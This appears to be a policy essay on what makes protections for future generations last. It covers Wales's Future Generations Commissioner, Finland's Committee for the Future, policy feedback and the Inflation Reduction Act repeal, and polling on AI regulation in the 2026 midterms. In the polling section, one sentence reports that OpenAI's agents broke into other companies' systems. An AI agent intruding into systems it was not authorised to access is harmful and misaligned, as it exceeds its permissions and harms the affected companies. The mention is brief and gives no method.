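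The official decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (Drakeford, 2019), gives a less flattering account. Drakeford explains that the cabinet had decided in April not to pay for the road because of its cost and because the government's finances were uncertain. Without the money, the government could not justify compulsorily buying the land. He added that he would have refused even if the road had been affordable, because he gave more weight to environmental damage than the planning inspector had.

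Lack of money would therefore have stopped the road even without the Act. The Act could have influenced the second reason, since the letter lists the government's well-being objectives among many things Drakeford considered. But the inspector backed the road after an inquiry at which Howe had opposed it. Drakeford's predecessor as first minister, Carwyn Jones, had also supported it, according to BBC News' *M4 relief road*, and he was subject to the same Act. The change of leader explains the different judgement more simply than the Act does. Howe may have strengthened Drakeford's case, but the evidence that she changed the decision is weak.

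The decision may not last either. In October 2026 the Senedd passed a Labour motion calling for a relief road, though Labour was the party that had cancelled it. Labour's leader explained that the cost had been prohibitive in 2019 (Groves, 2026, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*). The cost has since risen to about £3 billion (Mansfield, 2026, *Campaigners condemn Labour’s U-turn over M4 relief road*). The Plaid Cymru government has ruled out the old route but is starting an 18-month study of other road options (Welsh Government, *Plans for third Menai crossing and roads-based solution for M4 around Newport*).

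There is better evidence for smaller changes to how government works. In *WQ98173* (2026), a written answer to the Senedd, the responsible minister says that the commissioner's 2022 review of the government's work led directly to an internal improvement plan, and that the commissioner was a leading factor in a new duty on socially responsible procurement. Ministers have an interest in praising an office they created, and the Institute of Welsh Affairs told the Senedd committee it was unclear whether the reviews had changed anything. Still, it is easier to attribute an improvement plan to the commissioner when it responds to the commissioner's review than it is to attribute the cancellation of a road.

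Lack of money limits these reviews too. Howe completed two, and Walker's office now lists a third, on Project Ynni (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Section 20 Review*, 2026). The office used to save up for reviews, but new accounting rules stop it from holding reserves, so it depends on extra money from the ministers it may want to investigate.

### Finland: a committee of insiders

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The government submits a report on the country's long-term future once each parliamentary term, and the committee responds. The committee also holds hearings and studies the effects of new technology. It rarely handles bills and cannot stop one, so few decisions could show its influence. Any effect probably comes from what its 17 members learn and take to other committees or into government.

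It has survived for more than thirty years, and other parliaments have copied it. Walker wants the Senedd to set up a similar committee.

### Does power provoke abolition?

The four cases suggest that offices with the power to obstruct a government lose that power or disappear, while offices that can only advise survive but achieve little. The researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop used the Israeli case to warn the Senedd committee against making the Welsh commissioner too powerful.

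Israel fits the pattern best, because members of the Knesset complained about the commission's authority. Shoham hardly ever used the power to delay, so the existence of the power alone may have caused resentment. But cost was also a reason for abolishing the commission, and might have applied to a weaker office too.

Hungary is a poorer fit because there is no good evidence that the government was targeting the ombudsman for future generations. The International Ombudsman Institute's *HUNGARY* describes a reorganisation that also absorbed the ombudsman for national and ethnic minorities. The governing party had a two-thirds majority and was rewriting the whole constitution. It may have disliked independent watchdogs in general and objected more to the ombudsman's independence than to anything this one had blocked.

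A weak office is not guaranteed to survive either. Although its opponents have less reason to attack it, its supporters also have less to defend. The Welsh Conservatives (2026) promised in their manifesto to abolish the commissioner, who has no power to block anything, as part of a list of cuts to wasteful spending. They did not win, but the Climate Change Committee, which also only advises, faces a similar threat from the Conservatives in Westminster.

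Finland's committee may also have survived because its members, unlike those of the other three, are MPs, so nobody in parliament can accuse it of being an external party. But some outside bodies with real power do survive. Germany's Constitutional Court forced parliament to strengthen its climate law, and the Bank of England still sets interest rates. Both have other important functions, and many people would notice if a government tried to abolish them. Blocking power probably did shorten the Israeli commission's life, but four cases are too few to separate its effect from those of cost, membership and a change of regime.

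A short life is not always a failure, either. Suppose an office does $e$ units of good a year and has a probability $r$ of abolition each year. It will last $1/r$ years on average, so the good it can expect to do in total is

$$\frac{e}{r}$$

An office with a 20 per cent annual risk of abolition lasts five years on average, and one with a 2 per cent risk lasts fifty. The shorter-lived office does as much good overall if it is ten times as effective each year and its achievements outlast it. They may not, because once the office has gone, a government can bring back a bill that the office delayed. For a risk that needs attention for decades, a long life is therefore worth more than this calculation implies.

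### The UN declaration

The United Nations adopted a *Declaration on Future Generations* in September 2024 as part of a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. Governments promised to take the interests of future people into account in their decisions, but the declaration is not legally binding. They also agreed to review progress at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028.

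The UN secretary-general proposed a special envoy for future generations, but it is unclear whether the post exists yet. Two reports on the tenth anniversary of Wales's Future Generations Commissioner role, in February 2026, disagree. Price writes in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* that the UN has proposed an envoy, while Business News Wales reports in *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* that it has created one. An envoy would have no power over national governments, so the post would be closer to the Welsh model than the Israeli one.

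### Who holds the guardian to account?

People born in 2080 cannot tell anyone today what they want, or remove a commissioner who misjudges their interests the way voters can remove a politician. An office that claims to represent them has to guess, and its guesses may reflect the politics of whoever holds the post. Howe thought the M4 relief road would harm future generations, but another commissioner might have supported it on their behalf, for the sake of their prosperity. For this reason, the Knesset member's objection to moral judgements from outside parliament has some merit.

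Defenders of these offices usually reply that we already accept representatives for people who cannot choose them. Courts appoint guardians for young children, and Wales has a commissioner for children's rights. Without an office for future generations, politicians would still have to guess what future people need, and they have stronger reasons than a commissioner to make guesses that suit themselves. People alive now can also hold the office to account on behalf of future generations, since a parliament can question a commissioner, reject the advice and appoint someone else next time.

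This is a good defence of an office that advises or investigates, because elected politicians still make the decision. It is much less convincing for an office that can block laws, because a mistaken veto would override living voters in favour of people who cannot say whether they agree. *Future Publics* (MacKenzie, 2013) suggests that democracy shapes people's preferences as well as recording them, and that public deliberation can encourage citizens to consider those who come after them. On that view, a committee of elected members that holds open hearings may have a better claim to speak for future generations than an appointed guardian.

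An office's accountability to people today also depends on who appoints its head. Welsh ministers choose and fund the commissioner who reviews their work. The Senedd committee recommended that the next government consider transferring both powers to the Senedd, ideally before Walker's successor takes over. It also recommended that the government consider letting the commissioner challenge public bodies in court.

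## Creating groups that will defend the policy

A policy that protects future generations may be more likely to last if it also benefits people who can vote, donate or contact a legislator now. In *Institutions and Climate Change*, Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from several disciplines and concluded that legal commitments can still be eroded if no coalition supports them.

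*Policy feedback* is the way a policy changes who benefits, who organises and what people expect, and so changes its own chances of survival. Suppose a law requires an engineer to certify every new building in an earthquake zone. Engineers train for the work, open offices and form an association, at first to share technical advice. When a later government proposes to drop the requirement, the association knows what its members would lose, and it has a budget and a mailing list. The government can still repeal the law, but it now faces opposition from a group that was not organised when the law passed.

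The engineers will probably fight harder for the law than the residents it protects. If 500 engineers each earn £40,000 a year from certificates, they have £20 million a year at stake. If five million residents each avoid £20 of expected damage a year, they have £100 million at stake, but each engineer stands to lose 2,000 times as much as each resident.

Feedback works best when benefits arrive quickly and people know they are receiving them. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, was running within a year of becoming law in 1965. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) contrasts it with the original Social Security law, which began taxing workers in 1937 but would not have paid monthly pensions until 1942, so that a reserve could build up. In 1939 Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940 and made them more generous, and in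 1950 it strengthened the pay-as-you-go system. These changes won the programme loyal supporters but reduced the saving for the future that the original law had planned. Any policy investment has this problem, because people pay first and benefit later.

Beneficiaries who misunderstand a policy may help destroy it. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare and charged richer pensioners up to $800 a year for it. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the maximum. Support collapsed, even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

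### One reform that lasted and one that eroded

The political scientist Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), studied American reforms that served the general public, often at the expense of organised groups. The public tends to lose interest soon after such a reform passes, while the groups that lost try to win back their privileges. Patashnik argues that lasting reforms destroy the old network of agencies and interest groups, so that different players dominate the subject afterwards. Later policies can also undo a law's purpose without the law being repealed, which Patashnik calls "smothering", according to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008).

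Airline deregulation lasted. Until 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board decided where each airline could fly and what it could charge. The law that ended these controls also abolished the Board, which would otherwise have argued for restoring them. Competition then bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from regulation. New airlines appeared, and companies invested in route networks suited to an open market. Returning to the old rules would have hurt most of the remaining companies.

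The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut tax rates and closed loopholes with the votes of majorities in both parties, but it later eroded. It left Congress's procedures for writing tax law unchanged, so lobbyists could go back to the same committees and ask for new loopholes. President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the law passed, was soon pushing for corporate tax breaks. Taxpayers generally gained from a simpler system, but no industry had built anything that depended on it.

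The comparison supports Patashnik's argument, but the airlines' case has a simpler explanation, which is that fares fell and passengers could see it. Patashnik and Zelizer quote the political scientist David Mayhew, who thinks a policy's survival may depend most of all on whether it seems to work. Airline deregulation could also drive its main opponents out of business. New safety rules will lack that advantage, because a law that restrains AI companies has to leave them operating and able to lobby against it.

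### Policies that last because nobody revisits them

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied whether narrowly passing a policy still makes a difference decades later. Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last, so simply comparing policies that passed with policies that failed would not isolate the effect of passing. Freitas-Groff therefore used a regression discontinuity design, limiting the comparison to more than 800 American state policies that had gone to a referendum since 1900 and finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that wins 50.5 per cent of the vote is hardly more popular than one that wins 49.5 per cent, so any large difference in what happens to them later is probably due to the result itself.

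A hundred years later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed. The gap was also about 40 percentage points after 20 and 40 years, so a narrow win adds about 40 years in force, on average, within the first century. Because the gap closes so slowly, Freitas-Groff estimates that the full average is probably 100 years or more. Charities that fund political campaigns often assume that a win brings a policy forward by only about five years.

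These results fit poorly with the theory of policy feedback. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people changed their minds after a policy passed, or that policies created their own support over time. A fall in salience fitted the results best. A subject reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and once interest returns to normal, hardly anyone tries to reopen the question. Policies that attracted more attention persisted less. Neither the topic nor the estimated effect on public finances made much difference to persistence.

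A preventive law against a risk that voters ignore may need few defenders as long as nobody powerful wants to remove it. Passing it at the first attempt matters a lot because supporters may not get another chance for decades. The inertia that keeps such a law in place also protects bad laws.

The results may not transfer fully to national rules on AI, partly because some states make measures passed by referendum hard to undo. California's legislature, for instance, normally needs voters' approval to repeal an initiative. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in laws passed by legislatures, though from smaller samples. In Congress, proposals that fail often pass later in a weaker form, so a narrow defeat matters less.

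The study also records whether a policy, or some version of it, is in force. A policy can meet that test without being properly funded, so the asteroid target that Congress set in 2005 would count as a survivor.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history, offered tax credits for clean energy until at least 2032. Its supporters deliberately tried to use policy feedback. No Republican had voted for the law, so they hoped that investment in Republican areas would protect it. By May 2025, companies had announced $642 billion of clean energy investment in Republican-held congressional districts and $187 billion in Democratic ones, according to The New Republic.

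Many observers expected the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy credits to create groups that would defend them. Brookings' *What will happen to the Inflation Reduction Act under a Republican trifecta* reports that 18 House Republicans asked their leader in August 2024 to spare the credits. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 who might oppose full repeal. The Republican majority was so small that a few defections would have saved the credits.

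In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a tax bill that would end most of the credits early. Twenty-one Republicans had signed a letter in March asking for any changes to be "targeted and pragmatic", and all but one voted for the bill, according to the news site Grist. Olorunnipa reports in *Biden’s climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it* that Republicans also held 17 of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment from the manufacturing credit, and that all 17 members voted for the bill. Only two House Republicans and three Republican senators voted against the final version, which passed in July.

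The law treated some credits differently from others. The table draws on summaries by the accountancy firm EY (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), among other sources.

| Tax credit for | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles (three credits) | Ended them on 30 September 2025 |
| Home energy improvements | Ended it at the end of 2025 |
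| Wind and solar power | Limited it to projects that started construction before 5 July 2026 or begin operating before 2028 |
| Manufacturing wind turbine parts | Ends it after 2027 |
| Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects | Kept it into the 2030s, followed by a phase-out |
| Clean transport fuels | Extended it by two years, to the end of 2029 |

### Why the beneficiaries did not save it

One explanation is that the benefits came too slowly. Factories take years to build, and by August 2024 companies had delayed or paused 40 per cent of the major manufacturing investments they had announced in the law's first year. A factory that has not opened has no workers who would object to losing their jobs. Most voters also knew little about the law. In a Yale survey in spring 2025, only 35 per cent said they had heard "a lot" or "some" about it.

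But the credits did change opinions in some places. The law paid a bonus for projects in areas that had many fossil fuel jobs and unemployment at or above the national average. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir 2026) compares these areas with others that had similar fossil fuel employment but whose unemployment was too low to qualify for the bonus.

Areas with the bonus gained 33 per cent more renewable energy capacity, or 11 per cent after excluding projects that companies had already planned. Construction wages rose by 7 per cent. Support for requiring states to use a minimum amount of renewable energy rose by 5 percentage points relative to the comparison areas. Among Republicans who did not feel strongly attached to their party, it rose by 10.5 points from 50 per cent.

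The local feedback therefore had an effect, but mostly on moderates. A Republican in a safe seat usually has more to fear from a primary than from a general election, because committed party supporters have more influence in primaries. Donald Trump had called the credits a "giant SCAM" and wanted to end them. When Senator Thom Tillis criticised the bill, Trump attacked him publicly, and Tillis soon announced that he would not run again. Members who had asked in writing to keep the credits then voted to end them, and fear of the party leader explains this better than public ignorance does.

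Party loyalty is not a complete explanation. The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, also passed without any Republican votes, but a Republican attempt to repeal parts of it in 2017, during Trump's first term, fell one vote short in the Senate. By then, millions of people had insurance through the law and knew they could lose it. This suggests that visible benefits can overcome party loyalty. However, Trump's hold on the party was also weaker in 2017, and one comparison cannot show which difference mattered more.

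The repeal was also easier to pass because members voted on it as part of a huge bill that contained most of their president's domestic agenda. Republicans from high-tax states accepted the loss of the credits partly in return for raising the limit on a popular deduction for state and local taxes from $10,000 to $40,000. Advocates of catastrophic risk policy had used the defence bill in much the same way, relying on members not to reject a whole bill over one clause.

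The beneficiaries won some concessions. The House version would have given most projects 60 days to start construction, while the final law gave wind and solar projects a year. Senators also dropped a proposed tax on some wind and solar projects hours before the vote. This outcome fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, since companies could not change a vote the president was watching but could influence deadlines few voters would notice. Several of the credits that fared best also belonged to industries Republicans already liked, such as nuclear power.

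The episode is strong evidence against the idea that spending money in opponents' districts will protect a policy, though the test came less than three years after the law passed. It also shows that voter inattention offers limited protection. On Freitas-Groff's account, the law should have been more likely to last because most voters ignored it, but its opponents had not forgotten it. A policy is especially vulnerable to opponents who care about it when the people it benefits do not know it exists.

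### Who would defend rules on AI?

The Inflation Reduction Act produced factories and higher wages, but a policy that only prevents harm creates far fewer visible beneficiaries, because nobody learns that they would have been a victim. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that when policies with widely shared benefits do gain defenders, it is usually because institutions have changed or because the businesses that provide a service want to keep their income.

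Rules on frontier AI could create several groups of this kind. Their likely behaviour has to be inferred from other policies, because these rules are too new to have faced many serious attempts at repeal.

| Possible defender | What it could lose if the rule went | Why it might be a weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Fees for compulsory audits | Their clients may want the rule repealed |
| Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities | Contracts and guaranteed access to unreleased models | They are few, and may depend on developers' goodwill |
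| Insurers | Information they need to set prices | They may refuse to cover the worst disasters |
| Security firms | Sales of protection against theft and misuse | Developers would buy much of it anyway |
| Developers that already comply | Protection from cheaper, less careful rivals | They would also save money |

Auditors and evaluators would have the clearest interest in keeping the rules, but little money to defend them. If ten developers each paid $10 million a year for audits, the auditors would earn $100 million in total. A one-month delay to a product that brings in $12 billion a year would cost one developer $1 billion in revenue. AI companies also spend heavily on election campaigns, so auditors would need allies.

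Insurers could be useful allies because they lose money when accidents happen. They would have reason to support rules that prevent harm, whereas an auditor earns the same fee whether or not the audit does any good. But insurers commonly exclude war and nuclear accidents from ordinary policies. If they also excluded AI catastrophes, they would have less reason to support rules that prevent them.

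The most powerful potential allies are developers that have already paid to comply. Let $a$ be what a developer would save each year if the government repealed a rule, and $l$ what it would lose each year to rivals who no longer had to follow it. On commercial grounds, it should defend the rule if

$$l > a$$

Whether companies will defend a rule depends partly on when they pay its costs. Suppose a rule requires a secure data centre, and a developer has spent $200 million on one that costs $5 million a year to run. Repeal would save the developer only $5 million a year, but would spare each new competitor the $200 million. If the rule instead required $40 million of audits every year, repeal would save the developer that full amount. Rules that require a large upfront investment should therefore win more support from companies that have already made it.

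They would also keep out smaller competitors, which is part of what David Sacks means by regulatory capture. Governments could instead try to win over the industry with exemptions, as the Scandinavian countries did by sparing heavy industry much of their carbon taxes. But exempting the largest AI developers would defeat the purpose of the rules.

### When supporters defend a policy that no longer works

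Fossil fuel subsidies show how well beneficiaries can protect a bad policy. *From Lock-In to Phase-Out* (Drake, 2025) reports that rich countries still spend about $100 billion a year on them, despite wide agreement that they are inefficient and harmful. Germany subsidised hard coal mining for nearly seven decades and stopped in 2018, after more than ten years of negotiation and compensation for those affected. Mexico moved faster. When it ended controls on petrol prices in January 2017, prices jumped by 20 per cent, and protesters stormed petrol stations and blocked roads.

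AI rules could become outdated much sooner than coal subsidies did. An audit firm that has trained 200 people to run a particular test has a reason to insist that the test is still useful, even if newer models have dangerous abilities it was not designed to detect. Developers may be happy to agree, since they know they can pass it. Auditors and developers would then both support a rule that protects hardly anybody.

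A law could reduce this danger by making the duty to test permanent but letting each approved test expire after a year unless the regulator renews it. Auditors would then want to keep the duty, but would have to compete to supply the next test. The regulator could also choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, so they would not depend on pleasing the companies they check. But an auditor that could lose its contract next year will invest less in the work and have less to lose from repeal, so some of the flexibility that keeps the rule useful would also make auditors weaker defenders of it.

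## How much voters care about AI risk, and whether to make them care more

Auditors and insurers may eventually defend rules on frontier AI, but supporters who want such rules soon have to decide how much to rely on voters. Congress ordered the asteroid search without any public demand for it. By late 2026, large majorities of Americans did want the government to regulate AI, but very few named it as the issue they cared about most.

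### Urgent to most, a top priority for hardly anyone

Two American polls from the same fortnight in May 2026 seem to contradict each other. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 40 per cent said extremely urgent and 37 per cent very urgent. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which issue Congress should make its top priority. One per cent chose AI, and 2 per cent chose it first or second.

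The gap comes mostly from the questions, though the polls also covered slightly different people. Fox's respondents could call any number of things urgent, while Navigator's had to choose from a list of 23 issues. The salience weights in Wlezien's model of voting add up to 1, so the average weight across 23 issues is about 0.04. If every voter gave AI a weight of 0.08 and the cost of living a weight of 0.2, AI would matter about twice as much as the average issue and still score zero in Navigator's poll.

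A score of 1 per cent could therefore mean that AI matters moderately to nearly everyone, or hardly at all. Abortion, education and housing also scored 1 per cent in the Navigator survey, but most campaign managers would still expect abortion to affect some votes.

*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, July 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they would most like local candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues came first with 29 per cent, followed by government ethics with 9 per cent. AI did not reach the 4 per cent needed to appear in the published list.

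The same survey asked adults which party they agreed with on twelve subjects. On AI, 51 per cent agreed with neither. The next highest figure was 33 per cent, on the budget deficit. AI may have mattered little to voters partly because neither party had offered them a position they recognised and liked.

Concern was still widespread in the autumn. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in October, 62 per cent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems and the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. Concern may have risen or fallen temporarily between the polls, but opinion did change on other questions. Opposition to letting AI choose military targets, for example, rose from 49 to 57 per cent.

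If belief in the danger hardly moved during such an eventful year, more warnings will probably not convince many more people. Campaigners who want AI to matter more in elections therefore need to get people who already believe in the danger to act on it when they vote.

In another poll, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC questioned 2,140 adults in late September. According to Boston 25 News, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Only about half thought promoting innovation was as important.

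Younger people were more worried than older people in the AP-NORC poll, but in the Fox poll only 69 per cent of them called regulation urgent, compared with 84 per cent of older people. Perhaps they have less faith in the government to regulate well.

None of these polls separates catastrophic risk from other reasons for wanting regulation. In the Reuters poll, 84 per cent saw AI as a threat to American workers, a larger share than saw it as a threat to humanity. A voter who wants "stricter regulation" may be thinking of layoffs, chatbots for children or electricity bills.

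### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the midterm elections of 3 November. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation then examined the results for signs that AI had mattered to voters. The most visible part of the AI issue was the *data centre*, a large building full of the computers that train and run AI models. Voters in many towns blamed data centres for noise, water use and higher electricity bills.

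Surveys taken around the election gave very different results on how much AI mattered to voters. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polls in which most voters said AI and data centres had been important to them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also relies on exit polls, but mentions an October NBC poll that suggests otherwise.

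| Source | What the poll asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, on NBC's October poll | The most important issue facing the country | 3% said AI data centres |
| Mills, on Buchanan's poll | What drove your vote | 1% said AI |
| Daily Caller News Foundation, on exit polls | How much AI and data centres mattered to your vote | 56% said they were crucial or a major factor |

The question behind the last figure has the same weakness as Fox's, because voters can call any number of things a major factor. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

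Reason replies that concern about AI may be hidden inside those larger issues. People who dislike data centres mainly fear higher electricity prices, so a pollster would record them as worried about the cost of living. Earlier in the year, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, had similarly predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026) that concern about AI would show up in polls as concern about jobs, inequality or the environment. This is plausible but hard to disprove, since almost any economic complaint could then count as a complaint about AI. If it is true, many of these voters want cheaper electricity, which safety tests for AI models would not give them.

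Individual candidates' results do not settle the matter either. Newsweek calculated in *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost at that point had records favourable to AI. But Republicans as a group scored much higher than Democrats on support for data centres, and in a Democratic landslide the losers were bound to be Republicans. The figure would be more informative if compared with the scores of Republicans who kept their seats. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count at least 47 successful candidates for Congress who had called for a national pause on data centres, but do not say how many such candidates lost.

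A survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 provides somewhat better evidence. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), an article by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. However, some people may have decided to vote Democratic first and then adopted the party's view of data centres.

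Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. They may have been fighting harder seats. Reason magazine suggests another explanation, that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so voters saw little difference between them on the issue. That fits Wlezien's model, since an issue cannot decide a vote if the candidates agree on it. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

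The clearest results came from local ballots, where voters could decide on data centres directly. In Mills's count, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests, and the places that voted for restrictions did not divide along party lines. Other counts differ slightly. But these were small elections, with 265,967 votes in total according to Slade and colleagues, and 21 of the measures were in Ohio.

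The ballot results are also weak evidence of whether voters worry about AI risk or want AI models tested. When the August survey asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres, 28 per cent mentioned the environment and 15 per cent their quality of life. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The evidence supports this. But an issue can influence politicians without changing an election result, because they act on what they expect voters to do at the next election. Hashim thinks a strong federal law on frontier AI became much more likely after the election, partly because the new majority had promised one and because the industry's campaign money had frightened fewer people than expected.

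### What the AI money bought

Most of the campaign money devoted to AI came from two networks of *super PACs*, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The figures in the table are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
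| Prominent backers | The investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The industry's network had the higher success rate because it spent much of its money on candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost. In South Carolina it spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

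The November elections were a poor test of AI money's influence because both networks spent mostly on the primaries. The Intercept found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

The biggest primary battle was in Manhattan, over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, Public First spent $15 million in support, and Bores lost in June. Money alone does not explain the result, because the field was crowded and Leicht had predicted months earlier that Bores would probably lose whatever the super PACs did. The industry won, but the race also mobilised advocates of AI safety, and Brockman cancelled a further donation of $25 million after OpenAI's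 employees protested.

Industry support did not guarantee that a candidate would agree with the industry either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI laws that its funders opposed. But the money may still buy access, and blocking a law takes fewer votes than passing one, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and 41 senators can block them.

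Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by the main committee of Public First, which supports stricter AI rules. Voters who hear an advertisement for such rules may therefore be hearing a message funded by an AI company, which will reinforce the suspicions of anyone who already worries about regulatory capture.

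### Britain: similar caution, no electoral test

British people also seem to support regulating AI and to be cautious about it. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with the technology. TechRadar's *Citizens want the benefits of AI* describes a later survey of more than 2,000 British adults for the software company Pega. About half thought AI could make public services faster or cheaper, but only 10 per cent wanted the government to introduce it as quickly as possible. That survey concerned AI in public offices, so it is a poor guide to opinion about frontier models.

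Britain last held a general election in July 2024, before the events that made AI a campaign issue in America. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Britain also limits what parties and outside groups can spend on campaigns, so an equivalent of Leading the Future would have to rely on lobbying. The American dispute over whether to make voters care more about AI risk may therefore not fully apply in Britain. When British voters pay little attention to AI, the industry has to persuade officials, and much less money is at stake in elections than in America.

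### The case for keeping AI out of the limelight

Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that more public attention usually does not help advocates of AI regulation, though many of them have assumed it would because voters are on their side. When an aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, politicians attach it to whatever argument they were already having. A critic of corporate power will present AI as another corporate abuse, and a conservative critic of Silicon Valley will present it as another reason to punish social media companies. Support for AI legislation then rises and falls with unemployment, prices and the popularity of the politicians involved, which have little to do with how dangerous the models are.

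Leicht thinks this matters most where a policy has to be exact to be useful. A slightly wrong rule on frontier AI could be worse than none. For example, if strict requirements apply only once a model is publicly released, companies may keep their strongest systems for internal use, where outsiders have less influence over them. Leicht puts frontier safety and international treaties in this category, and advises both the industry and its critics to settle them through technical compromise before they become campaign issues.

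Other policies cannot succeed without public pressure. Leicht's example is large-scale redistribution if AI destroys many jobs, which experts could not arrange alone. For such policies, Leicht advises preparing good versions of popular ideas in advance. Someone who expects left-wing politicians to demand a tax on the use of AI models could try to interest them early in higher corporate taxes generally, which Leicht considers just as popular and much better designed.

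Leicht's main example of what goes wrong is a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which some safety advocates had encouraged. Leicht says it was so incoherent that even its sympathisers defended it only as a way to "send a message". But Leicht accepts that raising salience is a gamble some people will reasonably take. Anyone who thinks the present course leads to disaster has less to fear from an unpredictable outcome.

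The results of 2026 give this argument some support. Public anger about AI has produced dozens of local restrictions on data centres, which do nothing to test dangerous models but may slow the industry a little by making computing power harder to add. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short pauses could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity. That would be a large effect, but nobody designed the restrictions to reduce catastrophic risk, and companies may respond by building abroad.

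### The case for mobilising voters

Advocates of mobilisation start from the problem of quiet politics, in which business usually gets its way while voters are not watching. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, made a similar point about AI at a Newsweek webinar that Mills reported on. He said that some industry leaders ask for regulation while hoping for very little of it, and cultivate both parties to keep it minimal.

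These advocates also think public attention changes what politicians fear. Alex Jacquez of the campaign group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be much more afraid of opposing voters than of the industry's money. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about AI or the power of technology companies in 136 races for Congress or governor, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. It argues that more than a hundred campaigns would not have chosen this message unless it worked, because campaigns test their messages carefully before paying for them.

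That inference is too generous, since campaigns copy each other and often pay for messages that fail. Reason notes that just before the election, operatives in both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centres were performing badly. But the advertisements do constrain their sponsors somewhat, because a member who campaigned against the AI industry will find it awkward to vote for the industry's preferred bill a few months later. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to provide them.

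Leicht replies that advocates of AI regulation, unlike small charities fighting the tobacco industry, have money, expertise and access in Washington. They can therefore bargain now, and the prospect of public anger gives the companies a reason to compromise. This is in some tension with agreeing to keep the subject quiet, because the threat of a public campaign is useful only if somebody is prepared to run one.

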